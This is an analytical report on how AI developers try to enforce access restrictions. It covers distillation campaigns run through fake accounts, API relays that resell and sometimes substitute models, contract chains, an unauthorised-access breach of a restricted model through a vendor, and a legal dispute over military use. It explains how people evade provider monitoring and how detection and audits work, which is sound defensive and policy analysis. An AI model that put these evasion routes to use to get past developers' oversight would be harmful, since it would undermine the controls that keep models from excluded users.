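In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, Anthropic attributed a campaign using roughly 25,000 fake accounts to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen. Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. The campaign was larger than any Anthropic had disclosed in February.

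Anthropic reported a larger number in September. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers distillation among seven kinds of misuse, attributed to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, as the radio station WDEZ reported. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Each account averaged more than 800 a day, compared with about 26 in the campaign described in June.

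The two totals overlap in time, so they can't be added. If both cover the same operators, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges either took place after 5 June or were missed in the first count. Neither explanation suggests that the restriction was holding. Growth could explain the whole difference, since it would require about 2.2 million exchanges a day over the 56 days to the end of July. In that case, traffic peaked after Anthropic had identified the operators and reported them to the Senate. If the first count missed a large part, Anthropic's detection in June was much weaker than the letter implied.

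Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, and had not answered the *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper, by the time it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The story quoted Tian Feng, a former research dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who attributed the accusation to anxiety about losing technological dominance and said that the whole industry uses distillation. The whole industry may use distillation, but that does not explain the accounts.

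In July, Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, made a separate accusation, alleging that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The Chinese Ministry of Commerce replied in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026) that such accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry also pointed to the very short interval between the American and Chinese releases. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, when Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three weeks in total because of the June shutdown. This makes it less likely that K3 owes most of its ability to Fable 5, but it doesn't rule out some late training on Fable's answers, particularly if a laboratory can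 redirect its traffic in a day, as Anthropic said MiniMax did.

The ministry had a point about evidence, because Anthropic's February post gave totals and descriptions but no logs that an outsider could check. Anthropic had written that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". US agencies have since supported the general charge. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. It names six of them, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax, and lists the American models each one targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop reported that the agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. The agencies may have had their own intelligence, but Anthropic shares its findings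 with the authorities, so the advisory may partly repeat what the developers told them.

### What threat reports leave out

Anthropic's September publication is a threat report, in which a developer describes misuse that it has found and stopped. Such reports help other companies recognise the same operators, but they don't measure how often restrictions fail. Anthropic wrote that its cases were the most notable and novel it had identified, rather than typical misuse. The report would therefore omit violators who asked only unremarkable questions, as well as any Anthropic never noticed.

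The ban counts in such reports have the same gap, because the accounts that a developer missed look like ordinary customers in its records.

In one case in the September report, misuse lasted roughly three weeks. Criminals stole API keys from companies they had broken into and used one of the keys to attack other organisations. An identity check would not have exposed them, because the account belonged to a legitimate business. The developer could only have caught them by noticing a change in how the account was used.

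Outsiders can rarely check what a threat report includes. Greg Casar, a US congressman, complained in a letter on security incidents involving Anthropic's models that nobody outside the company could evaluate its assurance about its safeguards while it withheld the logs.

### Traffic the developer cannot read

Some customers have zero data retention, which means the provider stores neither their requests nor the answers. Classifiers can still scan the text as it passes through, and the provider may keep the results. The provider also normally knows how much each account used and when, because it has to bill for usage, so even then it could have noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and timing. But it could not search past requests for a pattern it has only just learned to recognise, and an auditor could not check whether the classifier's results were correct.

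Storing text for a limited time only partly solves this. The campaign described in Anthropic's June letter lasted 45 days. If logs were kept for only 30 days, an investigator who began on the last day would have found the first two weeks missing, unless someone had saved that material earlier.

A developer may be unable to see traffic that goes through another company's cloud. On Amazon's Bedrock, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, even those that Amazon stores. Relays spread their accounts across the developer's API and outside clouds. If an operator sent half its requests through Anthropic's API and half through Bedrock, each company would see only half of the campaign, which might be too small to attract attention. Anthropic has begun sharing technical indicators with cloud providers and other laboratories, which helps once someone has noticed suspicious activity.

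In a private deployment, the model runs on machines that the customer controls or in a network cut off from the internet, so the developer may receive no traffic data. Some systems keep requests encrypted until they are inside a protected area of the processor, where even the machine's operator can't read them. A classifier can run inside that area, but the developer needs proof that it is running there. Without that proof, the developer has only a contract and whatever logs the customer agrees to show.

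Distillation can also escape detection because the requests really are ordinary. Uren (2026) writes in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that relays sell logs of their users' conversations to Chinese model makers, and that those users include professors, students and hobbyists. A classifier looking for repetitive prompts would not flag a student's homework question, though the answer could still become training data. Uren doubted that the US government could do much about this market. A developer might do better to look for signs of the relay itself, such as shared payment methods.

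### Monitoring and privacy

Customers have good reasons to object to being monitored. People give AI models trade secrets, medical histories and legal problems, and stored text can leak or end up in court. Anthropic's February disclosure also showed how much a provider can work out about individuals. The company traced accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek and described requests about dissidents and party leaders, which it thought were meant to train DeepSeek's models to avoid censored topics. The same methods could identify a student in China who used a relay to ask about a dissident out of curiosity.

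Developers can learn much about how people use a model without having staff read conversations. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system in which a model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and another step describes each group. Analysts see the descriptions, and the system hides groups that contain too few people. This works fairly well for detecting distillation, because tens of thousands of near-identical requests would form a conspicuous group, but poorly for detecting a lone attacker, whose activity may be hidden in the same way as any other small group. To ban anyone, some staff need permission to trace a group back to the accounts in it.

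A developer could limit that permission by encrypting stored conversations and requiring two employees' approval and a recorded reason before anyone opens one. An auditor could then compare the opened conversations with the flagged ones to find staff who had looked without cause. The customer would still have to trust the developer to protect the encryption keys.

Companies can also compare suspects without exchanging customer lists. Each company could run the internet addresses of its banned accounts through a hash function, which turns an address into a fixed string of characters, and share only the strings. A plain hash gives little protection, because there are only about 4.3 billion addresses of the older, more common type, and a computer can hash them all and look up the matches. Mixing in a secret key stops outsiders from doing this, but not the companies that hold the key. More complex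 cryptographic methods reveal only the entries that two lists have in common. A match would still need investigation, since a whole university can share one internet address.

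## Unauthorised resale of model access

A relay, like a university network, can put many people behind one internet address, but the relay's operator has no permission to serve them and a strong incentive to hide them. Suppose a student in Chengdu, a programmer in Hangzhou and a team collecting training data all buy access to Claude from the same relay. Each opens an account with the relay and gets a key that works only there. The relay forwards their requests to Anthropic under its own accounts and sends back the answers.

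### What the developer can no longer see

Anthropic sees an account whose registered owner may have passed an identity check but never met any of the three users. It sees the location of the relay's server, which may be in Virginia. It sees all their requests mixed together, so the homework, code and training prompts appear to come from one customer who uses the model heavily for many purposes. If the operator spreads the traffic over many accounts, Anthropic can't see all of one person's requests in one place.

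An auditor who examined such an account might find a genuine passport, a supported country and no flagged requests. Three people in China would still be using Claude through it, even though every control had worked as written.

The operator has much of the missing information because it has to charge its customers. According to Markovic, the latest version of the most common relay software includes user management and per-user billing. But the operator is the party least likely to share those records with Anthropic.

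Many legitimate services look similar to unauthorised resale from outside. The software firm with the document-search tool also sends many people's requests through one account. *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* (Cimpanu, 2026) points out that companies run comparable servers to store repeated answers and cut their bills. The difference between these services and unauthorised resale is whether the developer agreed to the arrangement, which nobody can tell from the network traffic.

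### Team Cymru's scans

In September 2026 the security company Team Cymru published a count of relay servers based on scans of the internet, not on any developer's records. It confirmed 10,867 servers in eight days and later raised the count to more than 80,000. The first 10,867 were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting provider had more than about 11% of them, so no single provider could have shut down the market.

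All but 58 of those servers ran one of two programs, the second a successor to the first. The scans therefore probably identified relays by their software and would have missed any built differently. They also counted servers rather than businesses, and one business may run dozens. Some of the servers may have been idle or shared among a few friends.

The researchers then examined eight days of traffic, from late August, to one cluster of 304 relays hosted in the United States. More than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to it, sending about 14 terabytes and receiving more than 7. Each address sent roughly 400 megabytes per day on average, far more than a person could type. Either automated tools generated most of the traffic or many people shared each address, in which case there could be far more than 4,000 users.

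Seventeen relays sent traffic straight to Anthropic's API, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading about 1.4. The researchers thought this volume could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but they could not read the prompts or answers, so they could not say whether anyone was distilling Claude.

The 58-to-1 ratio of data sent to data received is weak evidence of distillation. Models keep no memory between requests, so a programming assistant typically resends the whole conversation, including the code, each time and gets back a few lines. A distiller mainly wants the answers, and 1.4 gigabytes holds relatively few. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign that Anthropic described in September made nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Eight days at that rate would be about 24 million exchanges, which leaves under 60 bytes for each answer, or about one short sentence. These 17 relays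 can hardly have carried a campaign of that size over their direct connections.

The 81 gigabytes is only about 0.6% of what users sent to the cluster. The rest may have gone to other developers' models, to Claude through a cloud provider or a second relay, or somewhere the researchers couldn't see. Some of it may never have reached an American model.

### How to tell which model answered

A reseller who advertises Claude can save money by answering requests with a cheaper model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguishes substitution, where another model answers every request, from dilution, where it answers only some. Asking the model for its name doesn't help a buyer detect either practice, because the reseller can instruct it to give any name.

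Fingerprinting identifies a model from patterns in its answers. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, Internet Measurement Conference, 2026) uses 55 questions on which models tend to differ, covering competition mathematics, graduate-level science, recent events and geography. The researchers asked each of 24 models every question 12 times through the developers' own APIs, because the same model words its answers differently from one time to the next.

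They then turned each of the 15,840 answers into a row of numbers recording, for example, whether the answer was right, how many reasoning steps it contained and how long it was. For each model, they trained a classifier to tell its rows from those of the other 23 models. To test a gateway, they asked it the same questions and counted how many answers the classifier attributed to the advertised model.

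The classifier recognised 97% of Claude Sonnet 4 answers on the official API, so dividing a relay's score by 0.97 gives an estimate of the share of requests that reached the real model. For a relay that scores 58%, the estimate is about 60%. This assumes that the classifier almost never mistakes another model for Claude, and that the relay has not changed the model's instructions or settings, which could also lower the score.

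Another kind of fingerprinting represents each model's answers as a point in a high-dimensional space. The tester's best guess is the known model whose point is nearest to the relay's. The tester should also check how near it is, because some model will be nearest even if the real one is missing from the collection.

A statistical comparison of two sets of outputs is a narrower test of whether the relay's answers could plausibly have come from the official model. It doesn't require a collection of other models. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each picks some numbers more often than others. Suppose a tester asks the official API and the relay for a random number between one and ten, 100 times each. The official model picks seven 40 times, and the relay picks it 20 times.

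To see whether chance could explain that gap, the tester puts all 200 answers in one pile, shuffles them, deals them into two piles of 100 and counts the sevens again. Over thousands of repetitions, a gap of 20 or more turns up only about three times in a thousand. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that the relay doesn't behave like the official API, but can't tell from this test which model the relay is running, or whether it is the same model with different settings.

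### What relays deliver

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used both methods in *Real Money, Fake Models*. Most of them work at CISPA, a German research centre for information security. They found 17 unofficial services through code that researchers had published, and identified 187 academic papers that had used the services. Fifteen of the 17 were run by individuals who gave no verifiable identity.

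The team bought access from three popular services and tested eight models on each. Of the 24 combinations of service and model, 11 failed the fingerprint test and another three matched the right model but at a suspicious distance. False alarms cannot explain that many failures. In a trial on servers the team had set up itself, fingerprinting wrongly failed honest servers 3% of the time, which would produce, on average, less than one false alarm in 24 tests. The comparison of outputs found a difference in 40 of 66 tests. In the trial, it gave about as few false alarms as fingerprinting but missed 19% of the substitutions, while fingerprinting missed 5%.

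However, the headline figure is a misleading measure of whether a restriction held. Six of the 24 combinations involved models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Of the other 18, which were advertised as OpenAI or Google models, seven failed, but four of those seven matched a different model from the same company. For example, one service apparently answered with GPT-5 when the customer had ordered the smaller GPT-5-mini. A customer in China who received either model got round OpenAI's regional restriction. Only three of the 18 appeared to come from another developer.

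Two of those three are doubtful as well. The fingerprint test matched the "GPT-5" offered by two services to GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model, yet both scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that such a weak model should have scored much lower. They suggested that a substitute can perform similarly on standard tests, but the services may also have mixed in some real GPT-5, or the fingerprint may have been wrong.

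The study's largest accuracy gap is even weaker evidence of a fake. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of questions from a medical exam correctly on the official API and about 37% on all three services, a gap of up to 47 points. But its fingerprint was correct on all three. The researchers guessed that the services were running the real model with its reasoning turned off or reduced to save money. If so, customers did get access to the restricted model, but it performed worse.

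Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Lin and colleagues tested Claude models. They bought access from ten commercial gateways, six of which sold Claude Sonnet 4. The classifier recognised between 58% and 97% of the answers from these six as Claude, and only one gateway matched the official API. For GPT-5, the range across nine gateways was 13% to 97%. The researchers kept the gateways anonymous and did not say which had the developers' permission, so some may not be relays in the sense used here.

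The most recent audit, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 relays selling one or both of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The team picked questions that the official models could answer but cheaper models mostly could not, asked each one five times, and compared the scores with the official API's. Nine relays differed noticeably in the first round, and six of those still did when the team repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later. At the worst relay, the model sold as Opus 5 got 41% of the questions right in the first round, compared with 100% on the official API.

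Two relays that had passed the first round failed the second. One of them sold Astra at the official price. Some of its answers to a question about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature were correct, but others were wrong, stating that nobody had won it yet, so the relay may have been sending some requests to an older model.

Wu and colleagues did not call these relays fakes, because wording alone can make a real model look like a poor copy. In a pilot, Opus's score rose from 6 to 20 out of 40 after they removed an instruction about refusing. Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the chunks of text that developers charge for) than the official API did for the same request. The relays may have been adding long hidden instructions or inflating the count.

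Passing the test doesn't prove that a seller is serving only the advertised model, either. In simulations where GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, replaced Astra in a quarter of the answers, the test detected the substitution only 4% of the time. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* cites work in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint, so a determined seller could make substitution even harder to detect.

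None of the three audits took a random sample of the market. Wu and colleagues bought only from relays with English-language sites that accepted cards or PayPal, and sent every request from the United States. Relays that serve customers in China through WeChat may behave differently.

### Counting traffic instead of relays

A count of relays will probably overstate how many sell restricted models, because some deliver something else. The size of the overcount depends on the restriction. A relay that sells the cheaper Claude Haiku as Opus still breaches a ban on serving China, because the ban covers every Claude model. If the restriction is meant to keep only the strongest model from outsiders, it held for the customer who received Haiku. A relay that answers with a Chinese open-weight model breaches neither restriction, although its customers may believe they are using Claude.

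The number of relays is also a poor measure of volume, because one server might handle anything from a student's weekend project to a laboratory's entire training run.

The developer is better placed to measure how much output relays pass to excluded users. It knows how much text it sent to each account, so if it can link accounts to relays, it can add up the output they received. That total leaves out relays that the developer hasn't identified or that never send it a request, and weights the rest by their traffic. It would still include output resold to customers in permitted countries who only wanted a discount, so it is an upper limit on what the identified relays passed to excluded users.

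Team Cymru gave the affected developers the addresses of the relays it had found. Developers can block these addresses, but they can also use them as an independent list of known violators to estimate what share they were already detecting, which a ban count alone can't show. For example, if 400 accounts had connected to Anthropic from the listed addresses, and Anthropic had flagged 100 of them before receiving the list, its detection would be catching about a quarter of such accounts.

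The estimate would probably be too high, because relays that an outside company can find by scanning may also be the easiest for a developer to notice. It would leave out relays that connect through another server, and Anthropic would first have to exclude any innocent customers at those addresses. It would still be more informative than the ban counts developers publish now. Markovic's report on the handover doesn't include what the developers found.

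### Attempts to close the market

The joint US advisory on distillation from the NSA, CISA and FBI, published earlier that month, describes relays as a grey market of "transfer stations" and recommends that developers take three immediate steps.

The first is better detection. Besides suspicious prompts, the agencies suggested watching for subscriptions with far more use than is normal for their price, new accounts that immediately run at their maximum, and accounts with as much traffic as a large company. These signs point to a relay even when each request looks innocent. The software firm would have shown some of the same signs on the day it gave its new account to 200 programmers, so somebody would have to look into each case.

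The agencies also recommended subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, to make the stolen training data less useful. This would degrade the service for anyone the developer wrongly suspected, and for a student who shared an account with a distilling laboratory. A researcher auditing a relay could also wrongly conclude that it was selling a fake model, because altered answers from the real Claude might fail a fingerprint test.

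The last step is for developers, cloud providers and companies that bundle access to many models to compare what they see. The agencies reported that distillers automatically switch to another route when one is blocked. Anthropic could therefore record a sharp fall in relay traffic on its own API while the same users carried on through a cloud provider. To claim success, a developer would also need figures from the cloud providers.

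In June 2026, China's Ministry of State Security warned developers that using relays risked privacy breaches and illicit trading in data (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*). The ministry was also concerned that relays could be used to steal accounts and spy on developers' devices, and it advised people to choose authorised platforms (The Star, 2026, *Leaks and backdoors*). That advice is hard to follow for anyone in China who wants Claude, because Anthropic doesn't sell it there.

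The warning does not seem to have reduced demand much. By October the market for Claude had expanded rapidly, according to a report summarised in IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026). However, four of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by the time they wrote, though they did not link the closures to any enforcement.

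In November, Feldman (2026) argued in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, published on the legal site Lawfare, that Washington already has the tools to go after the resellers. They are not hard to find, since they advertise openly and take payment in yuan. An occupant of one Beijing office building told The Information that six of the building's roughly 30 tenants were resellers (*How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*).

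It is easier to find the sellers than to take legal action against them. An American court can do little to a seller in Beijing without China's help, and Uren doubted that the US government could do much about the market. But the cluster of 304 relays ran on rented servers in the United States, so investigators could seek records from the hosting companies. If they obtained a relay's own billing records, they could see how much each customer had used, which developers cannot see. They might also be able to trace payments, which could help show how much a relay sold but not which model handled the requests. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) examines how cryptocurrency supports the market, though Chainalysis has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells software for tracing such payments.

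### Prices and regional bans

Zhang and colleagues attribute the market to high official prices, payment obstacles and regional restrictions. The papers they collected came mostly from researchers in places such as China, where some of the models are not officially available. Zhang and colleagues did not treat buying from a relay as misconduct in itself, since many of these researchers had no official way to use a model that their field expected them to study.

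Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found resellers offering Claude access for as little as 10% of the official price, according to Tom's Hardware. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes a package that offered $3,333 worth of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60. A reseller paying list price would lose money at these rates. Qian's explanations for the low prices include resellers substituting other models and selling customers' prompts and answers as training data.

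Ten of the 20 relays that Wu and colleagues tested charged at least as much as the developer, so low prices don't fully explain why people use relays. Customers of these ten may have wanted one bill for several companies' models, or a way to pay that the developer didn't offer. A high price didn't guarantee the real model. In the first round, two of these ten relays differed from the official API, compared with seven of the ten cheaper ones, but with so few relays the gap could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between price and loss of accuracy.

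They suggest that developers offer academic discounts, sponsor research access, and support collaborations in which a co-author in a permitted country runs the queries. A discount would probably win back some honest researchers in countries that developers already serve. It is unlikely to attract people who are content to pay 5% of the official price, and it would not help someone in China, where Anthropic does not sell access. Collaborations would help there, but the co-author would be passing Claude's answers to people whom the regional rule is meant to exclude.

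Whether a developer should make an exception for academics depends on why it has the rule. If it wants to keep Claude away from companies that a hostile government can compel, it may not want to exempt universities in the same country. If it is mainly worried about distillation, a few hundred named academics with modest usage limits pose little risk. Letting them in would also take some ordinary customers away from the relays, leaving distillers with less traffic to hide in. The developer could no longer claim that nobody in China uses its model, but it already cannot support that claim.

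## Authorised resellers, contractors and companies that build on the model

Cloud platforms and many software companies provide access to a model with the developer's agreement, unlike relays, which sell it without permission. The developer relies on contracts to make these companies apply its rules.

### How a contract carries a restriction

A contract generally binds only the parties that agreed to it. In the earlier example, AWS sells Claude to a software firm, the firm sells its document-search tool to a contractor, and the contractor's engineer uses the tool. If the contractor turns out to have a Chinese parent company, Anthropic may have no contract with it to enforce.

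Flow-down terms are meant to fill this gap by obliging a reseller or integrator to bind its own customers to the developer's rules. AWS would have to put the ownership rule in its contract with the software firm, and the firm would have to put it in its contract with the contractor. If the firm still uses a standard contract from 2023 that doesn't mention ownership, the contractor hasn't breached that contract, and the firm may have trouble ending the contractor's access.

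Contracts can also give each company the right to audit the next one's records. If Anthropic could inspect how AWS screens business customers, it would still learn nothing about how the software firm screens the contractor, unless AWS had the same right over the firm and was willing to use it on a paying customer.

A duty to report requires a reseller to tell the developer about violations within a set time. The reseller has to notice them first, and then admit its failure to a company that could end its contract. So a year without reports could mean that there were no violations or that nobody looked for them.

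Keeping someone out ultimately depends on the right to suspend their access. Anthropic would hesitate to withdraw a model from all of AWS over one contractor. It would be more likely to use a less drastic term that let it require the software firm, through AWS, to cut off one customer within a day.

An auditor could test these terms by picking 50 of the software firm's customers at random and looking for a dated check of each customer's owners, a decision, and a contract that contains the ownership rule. The auditor should also ask how many customers the firm has refused under the rule. If it has 3,000 customers and has never turned one away, it may be copying the rule into its contracts without applying it. Outsiders can rarely check even the wording, because companies usually keep negotiated contracts confidential.

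### Three links at 90%

Suppose AWS, the software firm and the contractor each enforce a rule in 90% of cases, and their lapses are unrelated. The rule then holds in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of cases, although each company could truthfully report 90%. A fourth company with the same rate would lower the total to about 66%. For the rule to hold in 90% of cases across three companies, each would have to enforce it in about 96.5%.

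In practice the lapses may be related. If all three companies miss the same cases, perhaps because they use the same incomplete business register, coverage stays at 90%. In the worst case, each company misses different cases and coverage falls to 70%, which is close to the result for unrelated lapses.

Adding links makes a chain less reliable when every link has to do its part, but more reliable when any single link can stop a violator. If three companies scanned the same requests and each independently caught 90% of the dangerous ones, only one in a thousand dangerous requests would get past all three. Rules about content can have this kind of backup because the text passes through several companies' systems, but rules about who the customer is usually can't, because often only one company knows.

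An average is also misleading because excluded users choose their supplier. If one reseller in ten never asks about ownership, a company that one reseller refuses can try others until it finds the one that doesn't ask.

### What the developer sees on each route

AWS, Google and Microsoft publish documentation on how they handle Claude traffic, and their arrangements differ.

| Route | What Anthropic can see of prompts and answers | Who knows the paying customer |
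|---|---|---|
| Direct sale | Its own logs, unless the customer has zero data retention | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | No text; possibly anonymised figures from classifiers | AWS |
| Google Cloud | Retained text for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Google shares | Google |
| Microsoft Foundry | Traffic to the model, which Anthropic runs itself | Microsoft |
| Integrator's product | The integrator's combined traffic at most, depending on where it buys the model | The integrator |

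Only a direct sale gives Anthropic both the customer's identity and the text, and even then it may not know the customer's own users.

A regulator who wanted to know how many Chinese-owned companies used Fable 5 last month would therefore need answers from at least four companies, and all of them would have to define ownership the same way. The regulator would also need to know how much output went through each route. If 40% went through clouds that Anthropic can't see into, a perfect audit of Anthropic's direct customers would cover only 60% of the output.

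### A recall at AWS and a gap at Azure China

After the June 2026 order against foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, AWS said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). AWS said this late on the Friday the order arrived, so a developer can evidently get a model removed from a major cloud within hours.

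AWS didn't need to know anything about its customers to carry out Anthropic's recall instruction. If Anthropic had asked it to revoke access only for foreign nationals, or only for companies with Chinese parents, AWS would first have had to identify those customers, and it would have had no way to identify the people behind an integrator's account. The recall is therefore good evidence that a cloud provider can remove a model, but not that it can enforce a selective rule.

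In an older case, Microsoft openly sold access to OpenAI's models in China, where OpenAI did not offer them. In June 2024 OpenAI announced a crackdown on developers in China who were covertly using its technology. The following month, The Information's *OpenAI's China Ban Doesn't Apply to Microsoft's Azure China* (2024) reported that Chinese businesses could get the models by signing up for Azure China, a version of its cloud that Microsoft operated through a joint venture with a local company, 21Vianet. Microsoft advertised the service publicly, and three customers confirmed that they had access.

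Microsoft was apparently not breaking any rule, so auditing would not have revealed a breach. OpenAI's restriction covered its own service, and Microsoft sold the same models on its own terms. The statement "OpenAI does not offer its models in China" was true, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that businesses in China could not use them. An assessor should therefore establish which routes a restriction covers before checking how well it is enforced.

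The Azure purchases of Claude that journalists reported in July 2026 were different, because they did break the developer's rule.

### The Mythos Preview breach

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because it was so good at attacking software. In testing, the model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave selected organisations access for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners were Anthropic and 11 others, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. About 40 more organisations got access.

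A small group of outsiders began using the model the same day, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). They got in through the computing environment of an Anthropic contractor, reportedly with help from someone employed at such a company. The members knew each other from a private Discord channel about unreleased AI models.

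Bloomberg revealed this on 21 April, two weeks after the launch. The group had given Bloomberg's reporters screenshots and a live demonstration. It had been using Mythos regularly, though reportedly out of curiosity and not for cyberattacks. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) noted that the group still had access when Bloomberg published.

Anthropic said it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorised access" through a vendor's environment, which suggests that it learned of the breach from the journalists. The company also said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or extended beyond that vendor. The strength of that assurance depends on what the vendor's logs recorded, which Anthropic did not describe. If the logs didn't show which person was responsible for each action, an investigator could miss a second group.

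David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have the model. The first claim is plausible, but the second is a guess, since one group of hobbyists getting in doesn't show that anyone else did.

### What would have exposed it sooner

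Monitoring users' questions would probably not have helped much, because the group's members were curious about a new model and their questions may have looked much like an approved tester's. Two weeks of attempted break-ins would have been easier to spot.

Comparing names would have been more useful. Each organisation could have given Anthropic a list of the people it had approved, and software could have checked the list every day against the people who used the model. If the outsiders had their own logins, they would have shown up on the first day as unapproved users. If they shared an employee's login, the names would have matched, but the account might have been active on several devices at once or for 20 hours a day.

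A restricted release makes such checks affordable, because with only a few thousand users, someone could look into every false alarm.

Anthropic could also have listed in advance the vendor environments where anyone had a reason to use Mythos. A single successful request from an environment with no approved testers would then have been proof of a breach, without anyone having to read the request.

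A duty to report would have helped only if the vendor had noticed the intruders. The contract also needed to require the vendor to log individual users and send those logs to Anthropic daily, because a right to request them later gives nobody a reason to check them during the first two weeks.

### A customer that refuses the terms

In these cases the developer could at least insist on checks and withdraw the model from a company that refused. The US military, which had been using Claude since 2024, would not accept any limits from a supplier on its lawful operations.

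The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, used Claude in connection with various military operations, according to a court order that The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduced. Much of the detail comes from a later ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In November 2024 Palantir, a data-analysis company, announced that it would offer Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies on AWS. From March 2025 the department used special models called Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

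Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude by training it to behave in line with human intentions, running safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and having customers agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov's safeguards were much weaker. A monitor gave each prompt a risk score, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

The usage policy for military work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic also could not see the department's prompts, so it probably would not have known if the military had broken either ban.

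In autumn 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and could collect more information about Americans than its users intended.

The department's Emil Michael, who was negotiating with Amodei, later complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military used Claude in an operation. The executive had raised the question with a company that supplied the department with operational software. It is unclear from the court's account whether that company was Palantir, or whether the executive's concern was legal, ethical or about Claude's ability to do the job. Anthropic took no action to stop the use, and Amodei told the department that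 Anthropic had no objection to it.

The only check by Anthropic on a particular military use that appears in the court's account is an informal question that one of its executives asked an intermediary. That question became part of the case against the company. Any supplier with a contractual right to audit would have to consider that even an informal question had this result.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. The department formalised the designation in early March under two statutes. Anthropic explained in its appeal brief that this was why it had to sue in two courts.

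### Two courts on the same restrictions

The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Section 3252, the statute in that case, concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The court read it as covering covert acts, not a supplier openly insisting on contract terms, and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The court also found procedural failures, since nothing in the record showed that the department had considered less drastic measures.

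Michael had warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had hidden access. Neither side disputed that the company's role ended once it handed over a model. Deployed models are static, and the department and its cloud providers test each new one before use. The California court also noted that the government conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

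On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 for the government on the other designation, which rested on a 2018 supply-chain law. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, and that there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation. According to the law firm HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

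The two courts seem to disagree about Anthropic's power mostly because they describe different safeguards. Anthropic could not enforce the usage policy, because it could not see the prompts or switch off the model. Trained refusals are part of the model, so they work wherever it is deployed, without monitoring. But when Claude refuses a request on a classified network, the user sees the refusal and Anthropic does not. A developer can therefore restrict a use where it cannot monitor the model, but it cannot show how often the restriction held.

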